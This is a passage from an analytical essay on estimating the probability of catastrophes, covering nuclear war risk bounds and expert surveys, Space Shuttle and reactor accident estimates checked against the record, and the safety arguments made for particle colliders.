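When *s* is 1, this is just *S*. If a war would leave a tenth as many people to ask, the cut-off rises from about 5% a year to about 8%. If it would leave a hundredth as many, the cut-off rises to about 12%. The bound becomes useless only if almost nobody would be left. In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, Scouras (2019) writes that a nuclear war might kill billions, but he sees no credible scenario in which humanity would not survive and repopulate the Earth. If he is right, the correction is moderate. Some philosophers would not make the correction at all, because they think that being alive is itself evidence of a low risk and that this evidence cancels it.

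A limited nuclear war would leave plenty of witnesses, so we can estimate its chance from the historical record. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years between 1945 and 2026, which puts the yearly chance of a nuclear attack that stays limited below about 4%. If at least half of all nuclear wars would stay limited, the same bound applies to full-scale wars, even though a full-scale war might leave no one to record it.

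### Fifteen crises in a thousand years

Hellman's lower bound is much weaker. He counts one major crisis in 66 years, the Cuban Missile Crisis, and so expects about fifteen in a thousand years. (In the exchange with Cerf he expects about ten, plus a hundred lesser crises like the Russo-Georgian War of 2008.) He thinks at least one of the fifteen would probably end in nuclear war, so he considers 0.1% a year too low.

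Hellman's lower bound of 0.1% a year means one expected war in a thousand years. At one major crisis every 66 years, that is about one war for every fifteen crises. If only major crises could start a war, the bound therefore holds if each crisis has at least a 6.7% chance of starting one. Participants in the 1962 crisis disagreed about whether the risk was that high. President Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the chance of nuclear war at up to one in a hundred. Kennedy's odds imply a yearly risk of 0.5% to 0.8%. Bundy's imply at most 0.015%, well below Hellman's lower bound.

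In *Framing the Questions*, Scouras considers these the most compelling estimates anyone has made, because both men managed the crisis, but he thinks one could still argue for either. Bundy gave his figure 26 years after the crisis. When they made their estimates, neither man knew that a Soviet submarine under attack by American destroyers had been carrying a nuclear torpedo.

Even with Kennedy's odds, the yearly chance of nuclear war reaches 1% only if lesser crises add to it. If a hundred lesser crises occur in a thousand years, each would need a 2% to 5% chance of ending in nuclear war to bring the total to 1% a year. That range may be right, but it is a further judgment on top of Kennedy's odds.

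Hellman's method for making such judgments comes from engineering. Before a Concorde airliner crashed in 2000, no passenger had ever died on one. But its tyres had failed ten to a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. In the fatal accident, a tyre failure again pierced a tank, and this time the plane caught fire and crashed. An analyst could have seen the danger beforehand by studying how often planes had come partway to such an accident. Hellman wants to study nuclear near misses in the same way. According to one of the submarine's crew, its captain ordered the nuclear torpedo armed before another officer talked him out of it. Hellman suggests a chance of about 25% that the crew would have fired, partly because one of the two officers wanted to.

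Historians disagree about what happened on the submarine, so the incident is harder to count as a near miss than a burst tyre is. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, note that in other accounts the captain never came close to a launch. They collected sixty incidents that might have led to nuclear war but declined to give any a probability, because experts disagree about how close the incidents came. One study they cite argues that many came quite close, and another argues that none has come close since the Second World War.

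The number of crises is also uncertain. One event in 66 years is statistically compatible with a true rate between one every 12 years and one every 2,600 years.

A reader who takes Bundy seriously is therefore left with a range from about 0.015% to 5%, a factor of more than 300. This range is too wide to settle whether to buy the $1 billion precaution in the first section, which breaks even at 0.1%. If the same precaution cost $100 million a year, it would break even at 0.01%, below the whole range, and a government could buy it without settling the dispute between Kennedy and Bundy.

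The width of the range also matters for Hellman's original question. He says even 0.1% a year would be unacceptable, because a child born today would have almost a 10% chance of living to see a nuclear war (8%, in the table). At Bundy's rate, the child's chance is 1.3%. Bundy's rate still gives a 14% chance of war over a thousand years, so Schlesinger's "perpetuity" looks bad on almost any estimate. But no government sets policy for a thousand years, and any constant yearly risk makes war nearly certain over a long enough period.

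### The objection that the likelihood cannot be determined

In October 2022, many commentators were guessing at the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* responds with a careful version of the objection that such numbers are worthless. It argues that past frequencies don't help because there are almost no past cases. People can start from a personal probability and revise it as news arrives, but nobody can say which of two personal probabilities is right, as with Kennedy's and Bundy's. Pooling skilled forecasters' opinions also fails, according to the commentary, because forecasters rely on knowing how often similar events have happened.

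The commentary also gives a reason to expect estimates to be too high. Russian leaders gain bargaining power by making nuclear threats in public, while many of both sides' efforts to calm a crisis are private. Observers who revise their estimates after each threat will therefore raise them, even when the threat repeats an old one. A forecaster who knows this can give public threats less weight, but also has to guess how much less.

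Forecasts from that autumn did disagree. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), which considers nuclear war as a possible obstacle to AI development, lists two of them. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 16% chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within twelve months, and six weeks later the forecasting company Good Judgment gave 5%. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, reports that US agencies saw a 50% chance of nuclear use if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Someone could accept that figure and still say 5% overall if they thought Crimea had at most a 10% chance of being threatened.

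The objection is strongest when it concerns accuracy, not precision. Informed people with much the same evidence can give estimates that differ by a factor of thirty, and an event that happens once or never will not show whose was closer. A range built from their opinions therefore measures how much they disagree, and the truth may lie outside it. This is a serious problem for Hellman's lower bound, which depends on an opinion about crises. It doesn't affect his upper bound, which follows from the absence of nuclear war so far and some arithmetic. It also doesn't show that the remaining range is too wide for every decision.

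The commentary recommends using relative claims, such as "more than yesterday", in place of numbers, and treating nuclear use as possible, with a likelihood that "cannot be determined". These recommendations are hard to reconcile, because judging the risk to be higher than yesterday means comparing two probabilities. A defender could reply that a change in risk is often easier to judge than its level. For example, a mechanic can tell that worn brakes make an accident more likely without knowing how likely it is.

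That is enough for some decisions. The commentary advises Western leaders to make limited nuclear use less rewarding for President Putin, for example by assuring him that NATO does not seek to remove his government and hinting that this could change if he used a nuclear weapon. If such statements have no drawbacks, a government only has to know that they lower the risk. But withholding a missile from Ukraine would make nuclear use less likely and a Ukrainian defeat more likely. A government considering this needs to know whether the nuclear risk would fall by five percentage points or by a hundredth of a point, and "less than yesterday" is consistent with either.

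The 2023 National Academies committee took a middle position. It saw value in comparing options but doubted the value of an overall figure, because the uncertainties are large and decision makers differ in how much risk they will accept. Its examples of more useful questions include how much risk different investments would remove and which nuclear facilities to inspect most often. Among the usable methods, it listed Hellman's kind of estimate, in which analysts start with extreme bounds and gradually narrow them. In its 2024 follow-up, the committee advised analysts to start by identifying the decision their work is meant to inform. Hellman started from a broader question, whether deterrence is acceptable in the long run, which partly explains why it is hard to get from his answer to a particular policy.

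### What experts answer when somebody asks

In 2005 the office of US senator Richard Lugar asked 79 specialists for the probability of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. Their answers ranged from 0 to 100%, with a mean of 29% and a standard deviation of about 26 points. Scouras concludes that the respondents had no consensus and that most of them must have been wrong. He also criticizes the survey for not recording their assumptions or reasoning. No nuclear attack occurred in those ten years. This refutes the answers of 100%, but it is only weak evidence for an answer of 5% over one of 29%.

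*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger and more careful survey. It asked 110 experts on nuclear weapons and 41 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting competitions, for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The typical participant spent nine hours on two rounds of questions and explained their answers in writing. The median estimate was 5% among the experts, 1% among the superforecasters and 10% among 401 members of the US public.

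The table shows these medians and some earlier ones as yearly figures. Williams and colleagues converted the medians from the earlier surveys, and the figures for 2024 spread the risk evenly over 21 years.

| Who answered | Event | Median, as a yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 1997 | Somebody uses nuclear weapons in combat | 0.68% |
| Experts, 2005 (Lugar) | Nuclear attack anywhere | 2.2% |
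| Experts, 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10% of humanity | 0.11% to 0.12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 0.05% to 0.06% |
| Experts, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | The same | 0.05% |

The estimates differ partly because the questions differ. A single terrorist bomb would count in the Lugar survey but almost certainly not in the later ones. The 2024 question is closest to Hellman's but broader, since a war between India and Pakistan could easily kill 10 million people.

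Even so, the median expert's answer of 0.24% a year is just below Hellman's range of 0.3% to 3%, and about three quarters of the superforecasters gave answers equivalent to 0.11% a year or less, close to or below the figure he rejects as too low. A child born today has about a 19% chance of living to see such a catastrophe on the experts' median, and about a 4% chance on the superforecasters'. Hellman might reply that forecasters put too much trust in a long peace, and many of those who gave low answers did mention the absence of nuclear use since 1945. A separate problem is whether people with a good record on short-term questions are also accurate on questions like this one.

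Williams and colleagues report medians because a few extreme answers cannot change them much. A government that gave every expert equal weight would need the mean to calculate an expected value. A quarter of the experts answered 18.5% or more, another quarter between 5% and 18.5%, and a third quarter between 1% and 5%, so the mean must be at least about 6%.

In slides from September 2026, Bunn makes the more cautious point that even a chance of one in a thousand a year adds up over the long term. At that rate, the chance over a century is about 10%. The slides contain no new estimate.

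### From "too high" to a particular policy

Hellman and Cerf disagree about the numbers, but both conclude that the risk is unacceptably high and that the world urgently needs to reduce it. Someone can agree with them and still not know which measures would work. Scouras argues in his 2019 article that for many proposals nobody knows whether the net effect would be good or bad.

Scouras's main example is cutting nuclear arsenals. Smaller arsenals would make the worst possible war less deadly. But deterrence works through fear of that war, so leaders who feared it less might take more risks. A smaller arsenal may also be easier to destroy in a surprise attack, and Scouras thinks deterrence depends on how many warheads would still reach their targets after such an attack. He adds that fear of nuclear escalation may have prevented large conventional wars, though he rejects a well-known Pentagon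 graph of war deaths that seems to show that it did.

Bounds on the risk do not settle this argument. In the first section, the gain from a precaution was *rpL* − *c*, where *r* is the fraction of the risk that it removes. If a measure makes war more likely, *r* is negative. Suppose one analyst thinks an arms cut would remove 10% of the risk and another thinks it would add 5%. For a $10 trillion catastrophe with a yearly chance of 1%, the first expects a gain of $10 billion and the second a loss of $5 billion, before subtracting the price of the cut. At 3%, the expected gain is $30 billion and the expected loss is $15 billion. Both amounts triple, but the analysts still disagree about whether to make the cut.

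A higher risk does make it more valuable to find out who is right. If *r* is equally likely to be +10% or −10%, the average gain from the cut is zero. Learning which value is correct before deciding would be worth $5 billion a year at a risk of 1%, but $0.5 billion at 0.1%.

Baum and colleagues describe another choice for which knowing the total risk helps little. Some countries keep their missiles ready to launch within minutes, which probably strengthens deterrence but also makes an accidental launch more likely. Suppose that lowering the alert level would halve the risk of accidental war and double the risk of deliberate attack. It would then reduce the total risk only if accidental war had been more than twice as likely as deliberate attack. That is true whether the total is 0.3% or 3%, so the government needs to know the ratio of the two risks, as in Lackey's argument about disarmament.

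But Scouras's argument doesn't apply equally to every measure. Williams and colleagues asked participants how each of several policies would change the risk. Two of the policies were a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states and "failsafe reviews", in which each state looks for ways its own weapons could be launched by mistake. The third policy in the table would end the US president's sole authority to order a launch.

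| Policy | Experts expecting lower / unchanged / higher risk | Median reduction in risk: experts, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 89% / 11% / 0% | 25%, 15% |
| Failsafe reviews | 78% / 22% / 0% | 20%, 10% |
| No sole authority for the president | 64% / 28% / 8% | 10%, 3% |

None of the 96 experts whose answers counted expected the network or the reviews to increase the risk. They could all be mistaken, and some participants warned that a state might use the network to spread false information. Most of the experts came from universities and think tanks, and few were from Russia or East Asia. Still, this is very different from the dispute over arsenals, about which the survey is less informative. The median estimate among 25 experts was that a new US–Russian treaty similar to New START, which limited both countries' long-range weapons, would cut the risk by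 20%. But Williams and colleagues concede that their list leaned towards reducing nuclear capacities, while some experts think that stronger arsenals would make war less likely.

When the direction is fairly clear, rough figures can be enough. Survey respondents estimated what would happen if a nonprofit had $500 million to get the network adopted. The median expert thought the chance of adoption would rise from 15% to 25%, and that adoption would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.85 percentage points. Multiplying the ten-point rise by 0.85 points and by 10 million deaths gives 8,500 lives saved on average, at about $59,000 each. The superforecasters' medians, a rise from 10% to 18% and a reduction of 0.1 points, give 800 lives at $625,000 each. US agencies commonly value a prevented death at more than $10 million, so both groups' estimates favor funding the network, even though they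 differ by a factor of ten.

Williams and colleagues advise against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness, because the worst wars could kill far more than 10 million people and preventing them may account for much of the benefit. Including those deaths would strengthen the case for the network. Other simplifications weaken the case, since the calculation leaves out what governments would pay to run the network and combines medians of separate questions. The median superforecaster said the money would multiply the chance of adoption by 1.3, which gives a rise of only three percentage points and a cost of about $1.7 million per life. The decision is the same at that cost. It would change if the lower risk that participants had in mind came mostly from a friendlier relationship between the nuclear powers rather than from the network itself.

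### Multiplying likelihood by consequence

Scouras also objects to multiplying the likelihood of nuclear war by its consequences at all, because the product hides the difference between an unlikely war between states and a more likely but less deadly terrorist attack. For example, a 0.1% chance of 100 million deaths and a 10% chance of one million deaths both come to 100,000 expected deaths.

He is right that the product alone describes either danger poorly. Better locks on uranium stores do nothing about false alarms in a missile warning system, and a country can rebuild one city much more easily than a hundred. But an official can multiply the two numbers and still consider each separately. When two measures compete for the same budget, the official has to weigh a change in one risk against a change in the other, and without some way of combining likelihood and consequence, has to rely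 on intuition. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, gives reasons to distrust intuition here. In one experiment he cites, people judged a war that killed eight times as many people as another to be only twice as large. He also points out that the most likely number of deaths from nuclear war over the next few decades may be zero, so anyone who plans for the most likely outcome will do nothing.

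Scouras's complaint is also a stronger objection to expected deaths than to expected value, which depends on how bad each outcome is, not only on how many people die. If a country could never recover from losing 100 million people, that loss might be 300 times as bad as losing one million. The war between states would then have three times the expected harm of the terrorist attack, although the expected deaths are equal. Someone who still wants to avoid the worst outcome, even if the average outcome is worse, will need a rule other than expected value, but that rule will also have to use both likelihood and consequences.

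The same goes for comparisons with other threats to life. In *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*, Benton (2026) reports that a commission of 37 experts convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* compared seventeen threats by the years of healthy life that people could lose to each between 2025 and 2100. Nuclear war and the malicious use of AI ranked highest, above tobacco and obesity. Tobacco kills people every year, so its toll is fairly easy to project. The expected toll of a nuclear war is proportional to its probability, and the 2024 estimates of that probability by experts and superforecasters differ by a factor of five.

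## Space Shuttle losses and reactor meltdowns: estimates checked against events

Engineers have also estimated the chance of disaster for new technologies, and some of these, unlike nuclear deterrence, were then used long enough for disasters to happen. NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two shuttles with their crews. Commercial nuclear power plants have had three accidents in which a reactor core melted. People had published probabilities for both kinds of accident beforehand.

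### A thousandfold disagreement

The Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, described a disagreement inside NASA in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report. Working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

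The second loss came in 2003, when *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth. The table shows how likely two or more losses in 135 flights would be if every flight carried the same risk.

| Chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | about one in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 200 | 0.7 | 15% |
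| 1 in 100 | 1.4 | 39% |
| 1 in 50 | 2.7 | 75% |

The managers' figure is not credible after two losses. It was already doubtful after one, because it implied only a 1-in-4,000 chance of any loss in the first 25 flights. The engineers' figure fits the record well, but so do figures half or twice as large.

NASA had data that favoured the engineers' estimate. A range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Many of those were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for a mature rocket, and perhaps a little under 1 in 100 with special care. The Shuttle had two such boosters, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that these rockets had carried no people, and that with a crew on board the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether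 they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be. He suspected that managers either wanted to reassure the government, which paid for the programme, or had lost touch with their engineers.

### How dangerous the early flights were

NASA later estimated the risk at each stage of the Shuttle programme. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, applied the agency's latest risk model, which drew on thirty years of flights, to the Shuttle as it was at earlier dates. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, report that this put the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, quotes a newspaper account of the analysis that puts the risk at 1 in 10 for the sixteen flights ending with *Challenger*'s last, and at 1 in 90 by the end of the programme.

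By these figures, the engineers underestimated the risk by a factor of about ten and the managers by about ten thousand. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 matches the record over all 135 flights partly because later flights were safer than early ones.

The hindsight figures also come from a model, and the flight record can't confirm them closely. At a risk of 1 in 10 per flight, NASA should have expected two or three losses in the first 25 flights. It had one, and the chance of one loss or none was about 27%.

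Hamlin found that the risk barely changed over those 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It then fell in steps, mostly after accidents. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after *Challenger* cut the risk by about 40%. The risk later rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank and more debris began to hit the spacecraft. A piece of foam from the tank caused the loss of *Columbia*.

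Formal risk studies missed this danger. A 1995 study put the chance of losing a crew at 1 in 131, and an unpublished 1998 study put it at 1 in 234. In January 1996, the Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* reported another estimate of 1 in 248, compared with 1 in 78 just after *Challenger*. The estimates of 1 in 234 and 1 in 248 are more than twice as optimistic as the hindsight figure for the programme's safest years. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding blame much of the optimism on the studies neglecting human causes, such as poor testing.

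In 1983 an outside analyst, R. K. Weatherwax, used failure data to estimate the Shuttle's risk at about 1 in 35. He was too optimistic, but much closer to the hindsight figure than the managers were. The Shuttle's programme manager, John Shannon, said in 2011 that "there was no way to know at the time" what the real risk was, which is true only of an exact figure.

### Choosing passengers, schedules and escape systems

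Feynman thought the most serious consequence of the managers' figure was that it encouraged ordinary citizens to fly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the average American's chance of dying in a motor vehicle accident at about 1 in 4,000 a year. By that measure, a Shuttle flight was as dangerous as two weeks of ordinary road risk at the managers' figure, and forty years of it at the engineers' figure. If the engineers were wrong by a factor of two, the flight matched twenty or eighty years of road risk, and a teacher or an agency that would refuse at forty would probably refuse at either. The hindsight figure of 1 in 10 strengthens the case for refusing.

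At two flights a month, the managers' figure implies one lost Shuttle in about 4,000 years, so NASA could safely rely on the fleet to launch every American satellite. A risk of 1 in 100 per flight implies a loss every four years, 1 in 200 a loss every eight years, and 1 in 50 a loss every two years. In all three cases, a planner would want spare vehicles or other rockets.

The decision about crew escape is harder. According to Big Think, NASA gave crews no means of escape after the test flights because it expected those flights to resolve all the unknowns. Suppose that an escape system would save a crew of seven in half of all accidents, and that NASA valued each life at $10 million. Over a hundred flights, the system would be worth about $35,000 at the managers' figure, $35 million at the engineers' and $350 million at the hindsight figure. If it cost $5 million, NASA should have bought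 it whether the risk was 1 in 200, 1 in 100 or 1 in 50. If it cost $200 million, which is probably more realistic, NASA should have rejected it at the engineers' figure but bought it at the hindsight figure. An error of a factor of two in the engineers' figure would not have changed the decision at either price, but an error of a factor of ten could have.

### Warnings from flights that came back

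All 24 flights before the *Challenger* accident returned safely, but this record was much too short to settle the dispute. By the 5% convention used above for nuclear war, it rules out only risks above about 12% per flight. But those flights had also produced partial failures.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the booster rockets against hot gas. *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012) lists problems with these seals on 14 of the 24 flights. If one such problem in fifty led to the loss of a Shuttle, the seals alone would have made the risk more than 1 in 100 per flight. The managers' figure could be right only if fewer than one in 58,000 of these problems were fatal, and nobody understood the seals' erosion well enough to claim that.

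NASA officials took the erosion of the shuttle's O-rings on earlier flights as evidence of a safety margin. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius, and in tests a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so they claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety margin, because the design has already failed. NASA also had a formula for predicting the erosion, but measured values differed from its predictions by up to a factor of two in either direction.

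The same thing happened with *Columbia*. Johnson lists nine earlier missions on which the heat shield was damaged during re-entry. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that engineers knew about the danger behind each accident beforehand but underestimated it, largely because earlier flights had succeeded. Partial failures can therefore be misread, as when people treated the crews' survival as evidence of safety even though the number of flights with eroded seals was evidence of danger.

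### Building a probability from parts

With reactors, the authorities themselves argued that nobody can determine the probability. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts a 1957 study of the worst accident then imagined, which might kill 3,400 people. After polling experts, the US Atomic Energy Commission put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year), but admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact ...".

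In 1972 the commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to direct a more thorough attempt, which became the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400. American commercial reactors had then run for only about 200 reactor-years, with no meltdowns. A record that short rules out only rates above about 1 in 70 per reactor-year, so Rasmussen's team had to work out the probability from smaller events it could count.

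The reactor estimates used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system that should respond, depending on whether it works. The probability of a path through the tree is the chance of the first fault multiplied by the chance of each later outcome, given what has happened so far. A fault tree supplies the chance that a safety system fails. It works backwards from the failure to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Many of these individual breakages and mistakes are common enough for engineers to have data on them.

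Suppose that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, and that emergency cooling then fails only if both of its pumps fail. If each pump has an independent 1-in-100 chance of failing, both fail one time in 10,000, and the core melts by this path once in 10 million reactor-years. If there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance that a single mistake, such as a closed valve, disables both pumps, a meltdown by this path becomes eleven times as likely. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it is easy to leave out of an estimate because it isn't a fault in either pump.

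The study added up the paths and estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, or a 1 in 200 chance each year for the 100 American reactors expected by 1980. The stated uncertainty in its charts of accident frequencies is a factor of five in either direction. Applied to the core-melt rate, that factor would give a range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year.

### A sound method and an unreliable total

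The study's summary compared reactors with fires, dam failures and other hazards, and made them look very safe. Critics objected, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulating reactors, appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more. But they could not say whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. Poor data and common-cause failures might have made it too low, while cautious assumptions and the omission of people's ability to improvise during an accident might have made it too high. They were certain that the study had understated its uncertainty, but could not say by how much.

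One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted even the method, questioning in a footnote whether it could ever give much confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the upper limit set by operating experience. He was doubting whether such a study could achieve its purpose, which is to show more about the risk than the operating record does.

The nuclear industry had a more favourable view. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average was most likely twelve times too pessimistic, and at worst less than four times too optimistic. It also concluded that the error range was too narrow by a factor of 13. Both sides thought the study had understated its uncertainty, though they disagreed about the direction of the error.

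In its policy statement of January 1979, the NRC accepted the review, withdrew its endorsement of the summary, and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It still told its staff to use the study's component parts where the data were good enough, and it supported wider use of the method. In practice, the staff became wary. The NRC's own history, *The Reactor Safety Study: The Birth, Death and Rebirth of PRA* (2011), quotes one official's recollection that the decision "had a chilling effect".

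### Three accidents, counted several ways

Two months later, in March 1979, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Chernobyl followed in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Benjamin and colleagues count these three accidents in 15,080 reactor-years worldwide to the end of 2012, a rate of about 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year, or four times the study's figure of 1 in 20,000. If the study's figure had been correct, the chance of three or more accidents by then would have been about 4%.

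No commercial reactor core has melted since. With well over 400 reactors in the world, the period through late 2026 adds roughly 6,000 reactor-years and lowers the observed rate to about 1 in 7,000 per reactor-year, three times the prediction.

The comparison depends heavily on what people count:

| What counts, to the end of 2012 | Core-melt rate | Compared with the study |
|---|---|---|
| Each accident | 1 in 5,000 | 4 times as high |
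| Each melted reactor, with three at Fukushima | 1 in 3,000 | 7 times as high |
| The first 4,000 reactor-years only | 1 in 2,000 | 10 times as high |
| Only accidents from risks that analysts had recognised | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 times as high |

Counting each reactor treats the three at Fukushima as separate evidence, although one tsunami disabled them all. The third row, which Benjamin and colleagues offer as the rate in the early years, covers a period that ends soon after the second accident, and choosing a period that way tends to inflate the rate. The last row is their own defence of the study. They classify only Fukushima as a recognised risk, because the study had left out the poor control-room instruments behind Three Mile Island and the kind of operator error behind Chernobyl. This is a fair test of how well the team calculated the accidents it thought of, but a government deciding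 whether to build reactors needs the total, including accidents nobody thought of.

It is also debatable whether the accidents should be counted together. The study covered only American water-cooled designs, and Chernobyl's reactor was very different. Without Chernobyl, the count falls to two. Three accidents in 15,080 reactor-years are compatible with any true rate from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700, so the record is evidence against the study's figure but doesn't quite refute it. The record is stronger evidence against the industry's reply that the study was twelve times too pessimistic. If that were so, the true rate would be about 1 in 240,000, and three accidents by 2012 would have been almost impossible.

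A fourfold error could change some decisions. Suppose that a core melt would cost a plant's owner $2 billion, and that better control-room instruments would halve the risk for $100,000 a year. The break-even probability is 1 in 10,000 a year, so the instruments are worth buying at the observed rate of 1 in 5,000 but not at the study's figure of 1 in 20,000. If they cost $20,000 a year, the break-even probability would be 1 in 50,000, and they would be worth buying at either rate.

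Other comparisons leave far more room for error. The study estimated that accidents unrelated to nuclear power were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people than 100 reactors were. That ranking would hold even if reactor accidents were four times or a hundred times as likely as estimated. A weakness is that the charts count only deaths soon after an accident and leave out later cancers. Lewis and colleagues criticised the summary for not conveying the full consequences, a problem that a better core-melt figure would not have fixed.

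### Ranking the causes

Three Mile Island also tested whether the study had identified the right kinds of accident. The study had attributed much of the risk to small leaks of cooling water, human error and "transients", which are disturbances that require a reactor to shut down. In September 1978, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. Six months later, a disturbance shut down the reactor at Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency water supply.

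Three Mile Island supported the study's ranking of how core melts begin, and according to the NRC's history, the accident "saved a report". The NRC could have put more effort into small leaks and operator training without knowing whether the core-melt rate was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000, because the ranking doesn't depend on the total. But one accident is limited evidence. If one analyst had expected 60% of core melts to begin with a small leak and another had expected 10%, the accident would favour the first estimate by six to one, which is helpful but not decisive. The study also failed to anticipate the role of the control-room instruments.

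The study's ranking was less convincing for fires and earthquakes. The team had concluded that these added very little to the risk, but Lewis and colleagues were not persuaded. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through electrical cables and disabled several safety systems at once, the kind of common-cause failure that the method handles badly. Operators improvised to keep the core cool, which was also evidence that the team had underestimated what operators could do. Later, at Fukushima, an earthquake and the tsunami that followed cut off the power for cooling.

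Benjamin and colleagues suggest correcting such estimates by the ratio, in earlier machines, of the actual risk to the risk that analysts understood at the time. That ratio was about five early in the Shuttle programme, four to ten for reactors, about three for the American Atlas rocket, and about ten for the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, which engineers developed in a great hurry. If a model gives a new rocket a 1-in-500 chance of failure, multiplying by three to ten gives about 1 in 170 to 1 in 50. But the ratio was about one for the Delta rocket, which engineers built from an earlier design whose faults they had already found. Anyone using this correction has to decide which earlier machines the new one resembles, and those machines must have failed often enough for a ratio to be calculated.

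## Particle colliders: the chance that the safety argument is wrong

Nobody can check the probability of an accident that would destroy the Earth against past accidents, as engineers can with a reactor model. Physicists faced this problem with two particle colliders, machines that smash atomic nuclei or smaller particles together at almost the speed of light. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. The more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, started up in 2008.

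Before the colliders began running, people raised three fears. A collision might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, which could convert the nuclei around it into more strange matter until it had consumed the planet. It might trigger vacuum decay, in which a bubble of more stable empty space expands at the speed of light and destroys everything in its path. Or it might create a tiny black hole that, contrary to theory, did not evaporate but stayed inside the Earth and consumed it.

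### Natural collisions as evidence

Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly cause similar collisions when they strike the Moon, the stars and one another. If such collisions were dangerous, astronomers should see the damage. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues used this reasoning in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, a study for Brookhaven's director. They estimated that about 10^47 collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy had happened close enough for any vacuum decay to have reached us by now. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years, so they put its chance of starting a vacuum decay at no more than 2 in 10^36, or 2 in 10^26 if only nuclei as heavy as gold count. They also calculated that gravity in RHIC's collisions was at least 10^22 times too weak to form a black hole.

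Strangelets, which are small lumps of strange matter, were harder to rule out because physicists cannot calculate their properties reliably. Jaffe and colleagues argued that a disaster would require four unlikely things. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, strangelets would have to last long enough to do harm, they would have to be negatively charged so that they attracted nuclei, and a collider would have to be able to make them. The fourth is unlikely at RHIC because the heat of the collisions would tend to prevent strangelets from forming.

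They also looked for evidence on the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield its iron-rich surface from cosmic rays. Cosmic rays have caused about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei there over five billion years, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter. But in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) pointed out a gap in this argument. A cosmic ray hits the Moon at enormous speed, so any strangelet it made might also move fast and break up before it could do harm. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet made there could be almost at rest.

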